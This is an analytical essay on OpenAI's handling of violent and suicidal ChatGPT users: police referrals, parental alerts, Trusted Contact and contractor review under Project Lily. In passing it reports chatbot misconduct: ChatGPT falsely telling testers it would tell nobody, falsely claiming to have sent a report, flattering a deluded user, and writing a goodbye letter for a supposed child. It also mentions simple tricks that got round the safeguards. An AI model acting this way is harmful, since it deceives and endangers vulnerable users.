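These numbers are invented, and the real ones are probably worse. If reviewers received one conversation from just 1% of the suicidal users in NPR's weekly estimate, they would have 13,500 to read, nearly three times what ten people could read in a five-day week.

Hiring more people would shorten the queue, but reviewers may miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a conversation is a different task, but a reviewer who has just dismissed 99 chats as fiction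 may well dismiss the hundredth too quickly. Airports test for this by inserting images of fake weapons into what screeners see. OpenAI could test its reviewers the same way, using old conversations whose outcomes it knows.

For a suicidal adult, however, a faster review in 2025 would have made little difference. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that September that OpenAI was still not referring self-harm cases to the police, and adults could not yet name a trusted contact. Even if a reviewer had opened a log like Sophie Rottenberg's within the hour, they would have had nobody outside the company to tell under its procedure. That is hard on the reviewer too. Facebook's moderators could at least take down what they saw, and in 2020 the company still agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

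### What the figure of 200 can tell

OpenAI published the referral total on 30 October 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the looser threshold changed the number of referrals.

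Other counts give some sense of scale. The figures for the first half of the year come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| What OpenAI counted in 2026 | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house, NCMEC | January–June | 126,597 |
| Government requests for user data other than content | January–June | 620 |
| Government requests for content | January–June | 146 |
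| Emergency requests from governments | January–June | 28 |
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September | over 200 |

OpenAI made about 63,000 child exploitation reports a quarter, about 300 for every police referral. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and hash-matching makes some of it easy to find. No US federal law requires OpenAI to report a user who seems violent, and hash-matching doesn't find threats, which somebody has to judge case by case.

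OpenAI made more referrals to the police in three months than it received government requests for content in six. The periods differ, and one request can cover several accounts, but the company may now be showing the police more conversations than they ask to see. In the United States, investigators normally need a judge's warrant to get the content of someone's messages, while a referral needs only the company's own judgement. That is a good reason for outsiders to check some referrals.

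Two hundred referrals in a quarter is also only about 15 a week, among more than a billion users, so OpenAI evidently isn't reporting people wholesale to protect itself from lawsuits. It may be reporting too few. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021. If ChatGPT's users, roughly an eighth of humanity, killed at the average rate, they would commit about 14,000 homicides a quarter. The true number is probably lower, and most killers presumably don't discuss their plans with a chatbot. But if even one in 50 did, there would be about 280 people to refer each quarter, excluding false positives, which is more than the lowest total consistent with OpenAI's statement.

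### The farmer in Espírito Santo

OpenAI said that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support. One was a Florida television station's report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. The other, from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil.

According to Rijo's summary of that story, the farmer was accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

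His detention began about 20 June, 54 days before 13 August, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began, and he can't be one of the 200. He may still be a good example of what referrals do, but the company has not yet given a clear example of a plot that a third-quarter referral stopped.

It is also hard to say what this referral achieved. If the farmer meant what he wrote, it may have saved a child's life, which would outweigh a great many unnecessary police visits. If he didn't, he spent nearly eight weeks in custody and lost contact with his son over things he had typed to a machine. His release doesn't show which is true, because a court might tag a man it thinks dangerous, or one it thinks probably harmless when the possible victim is eight years old. The two months of messages also raise the question of whether OpenAI could have acted sooner. Its systems may have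 missed the early messages, or reviewers may have read them and waited for something clearer. The dates of the first flag and the referral would show which.

The defence lawyer's other argument is relevant to every referral. He says that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's text queries, without ChatGPT's replies. Even if the Brazilian investigators received only the queries, the replies might have been lost between the FBI and them, rather than left out by OpenAI.

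A log that omits ChatGPT's replies can make a user look better or worse than the full conversation would. Some messages are ambiguous without the replies. "Do the second one, but nobody must hear him" might refer to one of two murder plans or to one of two endings that ChatGPT had offered for a ghost story. The replies also show who introduced an idea. Brooks's messages alone would have shown a man announcing that he had broken the world's encryption, but not that ChatGPT had told him so. In other cases, the replies would make the user look worse. If ChatGPT had urged the farmer to stop and get help, and he had returned to the plan each time, investigators would have good reason to take him more seriously.

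Leaving ChatGPT's replies out of a referral would do little for the user's privacy, since the user's own messages are the most private part of the conversation. The replies are also the part most likely to embarrass OpenAI, which faces lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged violent users, so the company shouldn't choose which half of a conversation the police see. A referral should include the flagged messages and the replies around them, with dates, and any notes from earlier chats that shaped those replies.

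### Referrals that hit the wrong person

Police announce arrests, but they rarely announce that they visited someone who turned out to be writing a novel. The two stories OpenAI chose are therefore a poor sample of its referrals. The absence of well-known mistakes is also weak evidence that there are few, because the public record might look much the same if half of the 200 referrals had been wrong.

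Google's experience with child protection shows how such a mistake can happen. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted a doctor to see them before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, the company reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his data. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google refused to restore his account even after he told the company that the police had cleared him.

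Two parts of that case also apply to chatbots. The pictures looked incriminating without the nurse's request, which was not in the file Google examined. Google also rejected the father's appeal even though the police, who knew more than Google, had already decided in his favour. A company that refers users to the police should at least reconsider a ban when the police find no wrongdoing.

### What Anthropic and Google say

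Other large providers describe their practice in different terms, which makes comparison difficult. Google's policy on government requests lets it give data to an agency when it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention, so the policy covers self-harm, which OpenAI has not referred to the police. But the policy only covers responses to agency requests and sets no standard for when Google should report a Gemini user on its own initiative.

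In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into organisations. It said that it had banned the accounts, notified victims and coordinated with the authorities. That kind of case is easier to refer because the intrusions had already happened and left technical traces. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a gentler response to suicide risk. A classifier looks for signs of risk in the conversation, and Claude's app then shows the user a banner with crisis services, without informing any third party. This suits a classifier that is often wrong, but it does nothing for someone who ignores the banner.

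Anthropic's transparency pages go further than OpenAI's April account in one respect, because they have given the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The number of successful appeals is a rough measure of error. It misses wrongly banned users who didn't appeal, and most of the bans had nothing to do with violence, but it is more than OpenAI has offered on its referrals.

### Ending the chat instead

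OpenAI's October statement also described measures that need no reviewer. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Historians will get less detail too, but ChatGPT won't have to guess who is dangerous. It will have to make that guess for a second measure. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation on its own if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working on these earlier interventions with experts in mental health and violence prevention.

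Ending a chat may prevent the worst replies, because ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. It also takes effect immediately, even when reviewers have a backlog. A pause, unlike a ban, keeps any record of earlier flags on the account the user returns to.

The measure could most harm some people who are no danger to anyone. A common form of obsessive-compulsive disorder involves unwanted thoughts of hurting someone, often a person the sufferer loves. People with it may ask repeatedly whether they are about to do something terrible. A classifier could mistake this for fixation on harming another person. Unlimited reassurance isn't good for them, but a chatbot that abruptly ends the conversation might seem to confirm their fear.

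Ending the chat with someone who really is planning violence removes a chance that they might be talked out of it. Anthropic made the opposite choice in August 2025. When it gave two Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, it told them not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI's plan is easier to defend for a user who keeps returning to a violent fantasy than for one who has just named a victim. When a user has just named a victim, the chat should stay open and ChatGPT should refuse to help and try to calm the user while a reviewer reads the conversation immediately.

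OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one every six months. The report is meant to explain how the company detects and investigates violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, numbers of bans or numbers of chats ended, and that it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful. Anonymised examples would be interesting, but a company can always choose a few that reflect well on it. The time from first flag to decision would be more informative, as would the outcome of every referral, including those where the police found nothing or never replied.

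## ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

In August 2025, an OpenAI reviewer who read a suicidal user's conversation had nobody outside the company to tell. Parents have been able to get alerts about their teenagers since September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and adults have been able to name a friend or relative to be alerted since May 2026. Both kinds of alert go to someone who knows the user and are gentler than a police visit. But two groups that posed as teenagers in crisis in 2026 reported that almost no alerts arrived.

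### How the parental alerts work

A parent can get alerts only after linking their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. Either of them can send the invitation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent can link to several teenagers but a teenager to only one parent, and that either side can break the link at any time. If the teenager breaks it, the parent is notified, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens*. A linked parent can change some settings, such as the hours when ChatGPT is available, but can't read the teenager's conversations.

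An alert starts when software detects signs of possible self-harm. At the launch, BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* reported that a small team then reviews the case, and that OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or app notification if the team finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI promises in *Parental controls in ChatGPT* to give the parent only the information needed to support the teenager. It conceded that some alerts would be false alarms, but said it preferred this to staying silent. That seems right for most families, since a false alarm usually leads only to an awkward talk.

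OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* said that the company was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, such as when a teenager's life was under imminent threat and it could not reach a parent. Contacting the police in such a case would be an exception to OpenAI's practice at the time of not referring self-harm cases to them. OpenAI would also need to find out whether a parent had seen the alert, which an email or a text doesn't reliably show.

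OpenAI has widened the alerts twice since then. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish edition of its launch post. OpenAI said the change was not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Police had once taken guns from Jesse Van Rootselaar's household. If this rule had existed in June 2025, and she had been a minor with a linked account, OpenAI would have told a parent about her ban. In August 2026 OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders.

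The August change came with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the system automatically places users there if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates they are under 18. Placing them there doesn't link them to a parent, so a teenager can have every other protection but nobody to receive an alert.

### What happened when testers posed as teenagers

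OpenAI says it has committed to alerting parents with linked accounts within an hour. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found in an early assessment that alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours later.

Its research arm tested ChatGPT again in 2026, with more than 4,000 prompts on many subjects. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes how testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, then reran them on the same kinds of accounts once the teen version was active. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

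| Part of the testing | What the testers did | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health prompts | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | 2 |
| New accounts linked to a parent | Conversations of up to an hour on more than a dozen accounts | 0 |
| All testing | More than 4,000 prompts | 4 |

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) is the institute's own report on the new accounts. On one account, a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself. On another, the tester wrote in a half-hour conversation that she needed a plan to end her life. Neither conversation produced an alert, nor did hour-long conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

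Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that ChatGPT also told testers it would not tell anybody about their conversations. That promise is false on a linked account, even if the tests make it look accurate. With Allan Brooks, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake and claimed to have sent a report it couldn't send. In both cases the model evidently lacked information about what the rest of the system could do. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT because of such a promise may not do so again after a worried parent comes to talk to them.

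OpenAI disputes the results. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing happened before the accounts had finished linking. The company says it checks the parent's identity first, which can take several hours, because linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that draws on a Reuters story, adds that the group accepted that other accounts had not been linked long enough.

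The delay could explain many of the missing alerts. If the alerts were active on 13 accounts and none arrived, the chance of an alert in such a conversation was very probably below 21%, because at 21% a run of 13 failures would happen only about one time in 20. If the alerts were active on only four accounts, the same reasoning rules out only rates above 53%. Four failures therefore couldn't distinguish a system that almost never works from one that works half the time, though the latter would still be bad. Three hours may not have been enough either, since "several hours" can mean more than three.

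The institute suspects another explanation, that alerts depend on a user's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is, because all four alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. But those accounts had presumably been linked for weeks too, so the alerts fit both explanations. Testers could separate the two by linking an account, leaving it unused for a couple of days and then disclosing a crisis in the first conversation.

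If the institute is right, OpenAI may have done this on purpose. Waiting for repeated flags is a sensible way to avoid frightening parents over one song lyric, but it would miss a teenager who discloses a crisis once and could delay alerts about others. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use put their average at under 15 minutes a day. In the tests, an hour of talk about suicide was not enough to trigger an alert, and the average teenager would take at least four days to spend that long on ChatGPT.

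The headline figure of two alerts in 450 prompts would be more informative if it counted simulated crises instead of prompts. A parent needs only one alert per crisis, and a prompt can justify showing a hotline number without justifying a call to the parents. It is more worrying that, according to Tech Times UK, neither alert was repeated as the sensitive conversations went on, so a parent who missed one would not have received another.

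ChatGPT's replies did not make up for the missing alerts either. According to Fowler, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of the responses that called for a crisis resource before the teen version launched and in 23% afterwards. It recommended a specific kind of professional in 68% before and 58% after, although it suggested a trusted adult more often. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information for users under 18. Both findings could be true, since the testers' prompts are not a sample of what teenagers write.

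ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests. This test still ended with a rating of "unacceptable risk", although such funding would normally be a reason to suspect leniency.

The worst result came in November 2026 from *Safety Not Found*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. OpenAI had mostly left the group's complaints about harmful answers unanswered a year earlier. CCDH's researchers also posed as children. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all the cases where a simulated child appeared to be in crisis. The group rated 41% of the responses as harmful, and 82% when researchers used simple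 tricks to get round the safeguards. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old.

The percentages measure ChatGPT's answers, not the alerts. For the alerts, Newsroom America gives only "almost all". It doesn't report the number of simulated crises, how long the accounts had been linked, how long the researchers waited or any reply from OpenAI. If CCDH started its conversations soon after linking the accounts, OpenAI's objection to the October tests applies here too. CCDH is also connected to a lawsuit against OpenAI. It says its earlier research is helping Oregon, which sued the company that month for allegedly misleading parents about safety.

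Still, two organisations tested the alerts separately, and both found that they rarely arrived. OpenAI's explanation covers only the first hours after linking, which a real family would get past on the first day. It doesn't account for Fowler's report that the institute also saw accounts that had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how many flagged cases its reviewers dismiss.

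### Trusted Contact, step by step

Adults have no parent to link to, so they have to choose someone. OpenAI describes five steps in its announcement of Trusted Contact.

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. The minimum age is 18, or 19 in South Korea.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can name someone else.
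3. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message or app notification.

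The notice contains no part of the conversation. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* reprints a sample, which says that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". The notice links to advice on sensitive conversations. OpenAI asks the contact to check in, listen and help the person find more support, and warns that the notice may not exactly reflect what the person is going through. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that the feature is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts.

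The one-hour target is easier to meet if few people sign up. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure applied to 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million users a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If 1% of them had a trusted contact, reviewers would have about 107 cases an hour to read, enough to occupy nine people around the clock at five minutes a case. If half of them had one, the work would take nearly 450 people around the clock, not counting false positives. OpenAI would need to hire reviewers about as fast as it enrolled users, or the notices would start arriving the next day, as the early parental alerts often did.

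### A feature that users have to find

For now, too few sign-ups may be the larger problem. Rhitu Chatterjee, a ChatGPT user, writes in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that she had never seen a mention of Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. When a colleague who had never used ChatGPT opened an account, the app prompted her to pick a voice but not to name a contact.

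When the colleague asked about the feature by name, ChatGPT said she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee contradicted it. It then said, correctly, that the feature does nothing unless the user has set it up in advance. Trusted Contact also did not work in voice conversations, although people who talk to ChatGPT are probably at least as likely to be in trouble as people who type. OpenAI told NPR it was working on voice support.

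OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no number, and it has published nothing on outcomes. It also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone in serious distress who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is a bad time to ask, because the person has to open the settings, choose someone and send an invitation, and the contact then has up to a week to reply. Holly Wilcox, a suicide researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. A screen at sign-up could do this, just as doctors' forms ask for an emergency contact. Some people would skip the screen, but they would still know the feature exists.

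Enrolment limits how many crises the alerts can reach. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of suicidal users have a contact, the software detects 80% of their crises, reviewers confirm 80% of those, and 70% of the contacts see the alert in time. The alert then reaches somebody in time in about 2% of crises. Perfect software and perfect reviewers would raise that only to 3.5%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 4.5%. Unless enrolment is already high, adding a sign-up screen would probably do more good than improving the software.

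### The design choices

Asking for consent while the user is well is the best part of the design. It establishes whom to alert and whether the user wants that person alerted, neither of which a reviewer can determine from a stranger's log. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose charity runs peer support groups, told NPR about focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts. Participants wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Similarly, in a psychiatric advance directive, a patient writes down while well how others should treat them during an episode.

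However, a person determined to hide a crisis can withdraw this consent by deleting the contact as soon as ChatGPT gives its warning. A two-day waiting period would prevent that, but it would also keep notices going to someone the user had come to fear. Immediate removal is the safer default. OpenAI could still let users choose a waiting period when they enrol, since a person who knows how they behave in a crisis may want to stop themselves from deleting the contact immediately.

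The warning before the notice has similar drawbacks, though it is honest and lets the user phone the contact themselves, which is probably better than having a company do it. It also lets a novelist explain that a scene is fiction before anyone alerts her brother. But it tells someone who doesn't want help that help may be coming, perhaps an hour ahead. They might close the app, move to another chatbot or feel that they have to act quickly. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of this happens. Without the warning, though, users would learn from experience that ChatGPT contacts people without telling them, and many would stop confiding in it.

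Leaving out the conversation protects the user, but OpenAI may have withheld too much. The sample notice would read the same for a passing thought and for a plan for that night, so the contact can't tell whether to send a text message or drive over. Since users agree to the alerts in advance, OpenAI could ask them how much to share. One user might allow only the present wording, and another might let reviewers add that the danger seemed immediate, without sharing a transcript.

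The limit of one contact is hard to justify, because any one person may be asleep, on a plane or using a new phone number. If each contact has a 60% chance of seeing a notice in time, and those chances are independent, naming two raises the chance that at least one sees it to 84%. Each might assume that the other had called, so the notice should name the other recipient. A second contact also means that a second person learns something private, but the user can decide whether that is worth it. The parental alerts have the same flaw because a teenager can link to only one parent, who may be working a night shift.

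### Who is left out

Some people have nobody to name as a trusted contact. They may be among those who rely on ChatGPT the most, including the 0.15% of weekly users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Others have friends but feel unable to trouble them. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe others would be better off without them. She doubted that a chatbot could help someone overcome that belief, or replace a clinician trained to work with a patient to decide whom to choose. Sophie Rottenberg had people who loved her but didn't intend to tell any of them, so she might well have ignored an invitation to name one.

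For other users, the obvious contact is part of the danger. A controlling partner could insist on being named, and an alert would then reveal that the user had been confiding in ChatGPT and when they were most vulnerable. During a separation, the alert could be used as evidence in a custody dispute. Teenagers have less choice about who is alerted. A 15-year-old whose distress comes from a violent father, or from parents who would throw him out for being gay, can unlink the account, but the parent will find out. OpenAI's identity checks prevent links to strangers but don't protect him from a dangerous parent. Reviewers might read about the violence in the conversation that triggered the alert, and they should then be able to alert someone else, such as a child protection service.

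Teenagers who give a false age may miss the protections. Fowler reports that testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts that mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. After a week, ChatGPT had not moved any of the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13. OpenAI told Fried that its age estimate deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection. That may be a reasonable way to avoid treating adults as children, but a teenager in crisis may need the full protections sooner.

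Trusted Contact also does very little for delusion and mania. OpenAI has extended the parental alerts to violence and eating disorders, but in August 2026 it still described suicide as the only reason for notifying a trusted contact. Brooks's suicidal thoughts came only at the end of his three weeks of delusion. A notice then might have helped, but a friend could have used one two weeks earlier. Some cases are more dangerous to other people. heise mentions a lawsuit against Google by a man whose adult son used Gemini. He alleges that his son became deluded about a persona the chatbot had adopted, and that the chatbot urged his son to carry out armed attacks and played a part in his suicide.

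A person in such a state is unlikely to see any need to sign up, but they might have done so a year earlier, especially if they had been manic before and remembered the harm it did. People with bipolar disorder often agree with relatives on early signs to watch for, such as several nights with little sleep. ChatGPT could support this without anyone reading the conversation. For example, a user could ask it to tell their sister if they spent more than ten hours a day on it for three days in a row. Brooks averaged 14 hours a day for three weeks. Students before exams and programmers before deadlines would cause false alarms, but the person alerted would probably know the reason.

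Choosing the right person would still matter. Brooks might have named his best friend, Louis, who also came to believe in the discovery. A contact outside his usual circle, or a second contact, would have been more likely to object.

### Does telling a friend prevent suicide?

OpenAI bases Trusted Contact on the finding that social connection protects people from suicide, and its announcement quotes the head of the American Psychological Association saying so. Few researchers would dispute this, but most of the evidence is observational, and people who are becoming suicidal often withdraw from their friends, so some of their isolation is a result of the illness. The finding is also about having close relationships, and a text message from a company doesn't create one, though it may prompt someone already close to the user to help.

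Safety planning is closer to what OpenAI built. A clinician and a patient write a short plan for the next crisis. It lists the patient's warning signs, things they can do alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, professionals to call, and ways to make their surroundings safer. Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues (2018) studied suicidal patients in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Over six months, 3.0% of the 1,186 patients who received a plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the 454 who received usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways. A 2021 meta-analysis by Chani Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies with 3,536 participants and found 43% less suicidal behaviour among people with plans, but no clear effect on suicidal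 thoughts.

These results support deciding in advance whom to call. They provide much less evidence about sending alerts to that person, because in a safety plan the patient makes the call. The plan also has several other parts, and the studies can't show how much the list of names contributed. Making the patient's surroundings safer, which is another step in the plan, may well help more.

The nearest parallel is a trial in which suicidal teenagers named adults in advance. Cheryl King and colleagues recruited 448 adolescents in psychiatric hospitals and asked half to nominate several caring adults. Staff taught those adults about the teenager's condition and phoned them every week for three months. The first results, in 2009, showed no effect on suicide attempts, though suicidal thoughts fell faster for a few weeks among those who had attempted suicide more than once. A decade later, the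 researchers checked death records and found that 13 of the 225 adolescents in the comparison group had died, compared with two of the 223 who had nominated adults.

This striking difference is a good reason to think better of naming people in advance. But it is based on 15 deaths from all causes, in a follow-up that was not the trial's main test, and it would be surprising if three months of support had an effect that lasted over a decade. If the effect is real, the training and weekly calls were probably a large part of it, whereas OpenAI gives its contacts a link.

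On this evidence, Trusted Contact is worth offering but not something to rely on. Part of the case for it is that a needless call from a friend does far less harm than a needless visit from the police, so OpenAI can notify a contact on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police. However, a contact who gets several false alarms may ignore a real one. The serious risk is that a contact responds with anger or panic to someone who already feels like a burden. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking contacts to read its advice when they accept the invitation, instead of when the notice arrives, and by encouraging the two people to talk beforehand about what would help.

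OpenAI is also well placed to test whether the feature works. It could show the sign-up screen to a random half of new users and compare how often each group's conversations later showed signs of acute crisis, although users who moved to another chatbot would distort the result. More simply, it could ask each contact a week after an alert whether they had reached the person and whether the concern was real. Their answers would provide the first estimate of false positives from people who know the user.

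### What other companies do

Other chatbot companies have mostly given parents information about use, or removed the risky product, instead of sending alerts about a crisis. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced a weekly email to parents in March 2025. It lists how much time a teenager spends on the service and with which characters, but not what they discuss. The email could show parents that use had jumped from one hour a day to six, which a self-harm classifier would miss, but they might not find out for up to a week. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats. This protects only teenagers who give their real age, because those who lie about it can still use the adult version.

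Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see the general topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters. The next month, it said Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if a teenager repeatedly searched for terms linked to suicide or self-harm in a short time, and that it was working on similar alerts for conversations with its AI. Search terms are much easier to classify than conversations, and requiring several searches reduces false alarms. But a teenager may tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box. Google tells parents when a child under 13 with a supervised account first uses Gemini, but this notice isn't designed to detect a crisis.

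None of these features lets an adult name a friend to be alerted. Anthropic, which requires Claude's users to be adults, relies on its crisis banner. OpenAI's system is therefore more ambitious, and it has drawn more criticism partly because OpenAI promised alerts that outsiders could test. A company that offers only a banner has no alerts to test, but it also doesn't notify a parent or friend who might have helped.

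## Project Lily: what human reading costs in privacy

Before OpenAI notifies a parent or a trusted contact, one of its reviewers looks at the flagged conversation. A much larger group reads real users' conversations to rate ChatGPT's replies. In September 2026 Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work, known inside the company as Project Lily. The contractors aren't looking for people in trouble, but their work could make such people harder to find, because every alert and referral depends on what users type, and users who think strangers are reading may type less.

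### What the contractors read

Cox worked from leaked internal documents and real prompts. Contractors can see whole conversations, though not usernames. Patel (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under ‘Project Lily’* that reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the question and look for condescension, emojis, "AI-speak" and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They also enforce a rule against ChatGPT claiming human experience, for example by writing about what it likes to do "as a chef". The work pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and said the rules kept changing and often conflicted.

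Some of this probably makes ChatGPT safer. A model that flattered Allan Brooks less might have helped him more than any alert.

OpenAI tries to remove personal details from chats before contractors see them, using a program called Privacy Filter, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. A version that OpenAI has released masks eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test, it caught 98% of the details it should have masked.

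Even a 2% miss rate adds up over a long conversation. If a chat contains 40 such details and the filter's misses are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one detail reaches the contractor. Real misses probably cluster around unusual names, so a few chats would leak several details and most would leak none. OpenAI uses a tuned version internally, which may miss fewer details than the public one.

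Information that fits none of the eight categories is a harder problem. If a woman writes that she is the only vet on her island and that her husband, the head teacher, drinks, anyone who lives there can identify them both. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) points out that a sentence with no obvious identifier can still reveal who someone is when read with the surrounding text. OpenAI designed the filter to consider context, but warns that it is "not an anonymization tool" and can make mistakes with little context, especially in short texts. The company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

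Contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Patel reports that it can include hobbies, background and past requests, and Constantin adds that it sometimes shows where the user may live. Knowing the country would make the vet easy to find. OpenAI may need contractors to see the summary when they judge whether ChatGPT used its memory sensibly, but they don't need it for tasks like counting emojis.

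Similarly, four contract workers for Meta said they repeatedly saw personal data in conversations with its chatbot, and two had seen selfies, according to Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information.

### Two kinds of reader

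Project Lily and OpenAI's safety review both involve a stranger reading a private chat, but they have little else in common.

| | Project Lily | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improving ChatGPT's replies | Finding users who may be in danger or dangerous |
| Readers | Hundreds of contractors | A small team of trained reviewers |
| Link to the user | Usernames hidden | Reviewers can act on the account |
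| Way to opt out | Yes, for new conversations | None |

OpenAI gives four reasons why staff or contractors may open a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and to improve its models. Users can opt out only of the last, either by turning off model improvement under "Data controls" in ChatGPT's settings or by making a request through the company's privacy portal. The opt-out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

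A temporary chat also stays out of training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless the company must keep it for security or legal reasons or has already removed identifying details and separated it from the account. A conversation that has gone to Project Lily may therefore still exist after the user deletes it.

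Users who confuse the two programmes may expect too little human review of their chats or too much. Someone who opts out may believe that no person will ever read her chats. Someone else may hear about Project Lily and assume that OpenAI already knows about his suicidal plans and would have acted if they were serious.

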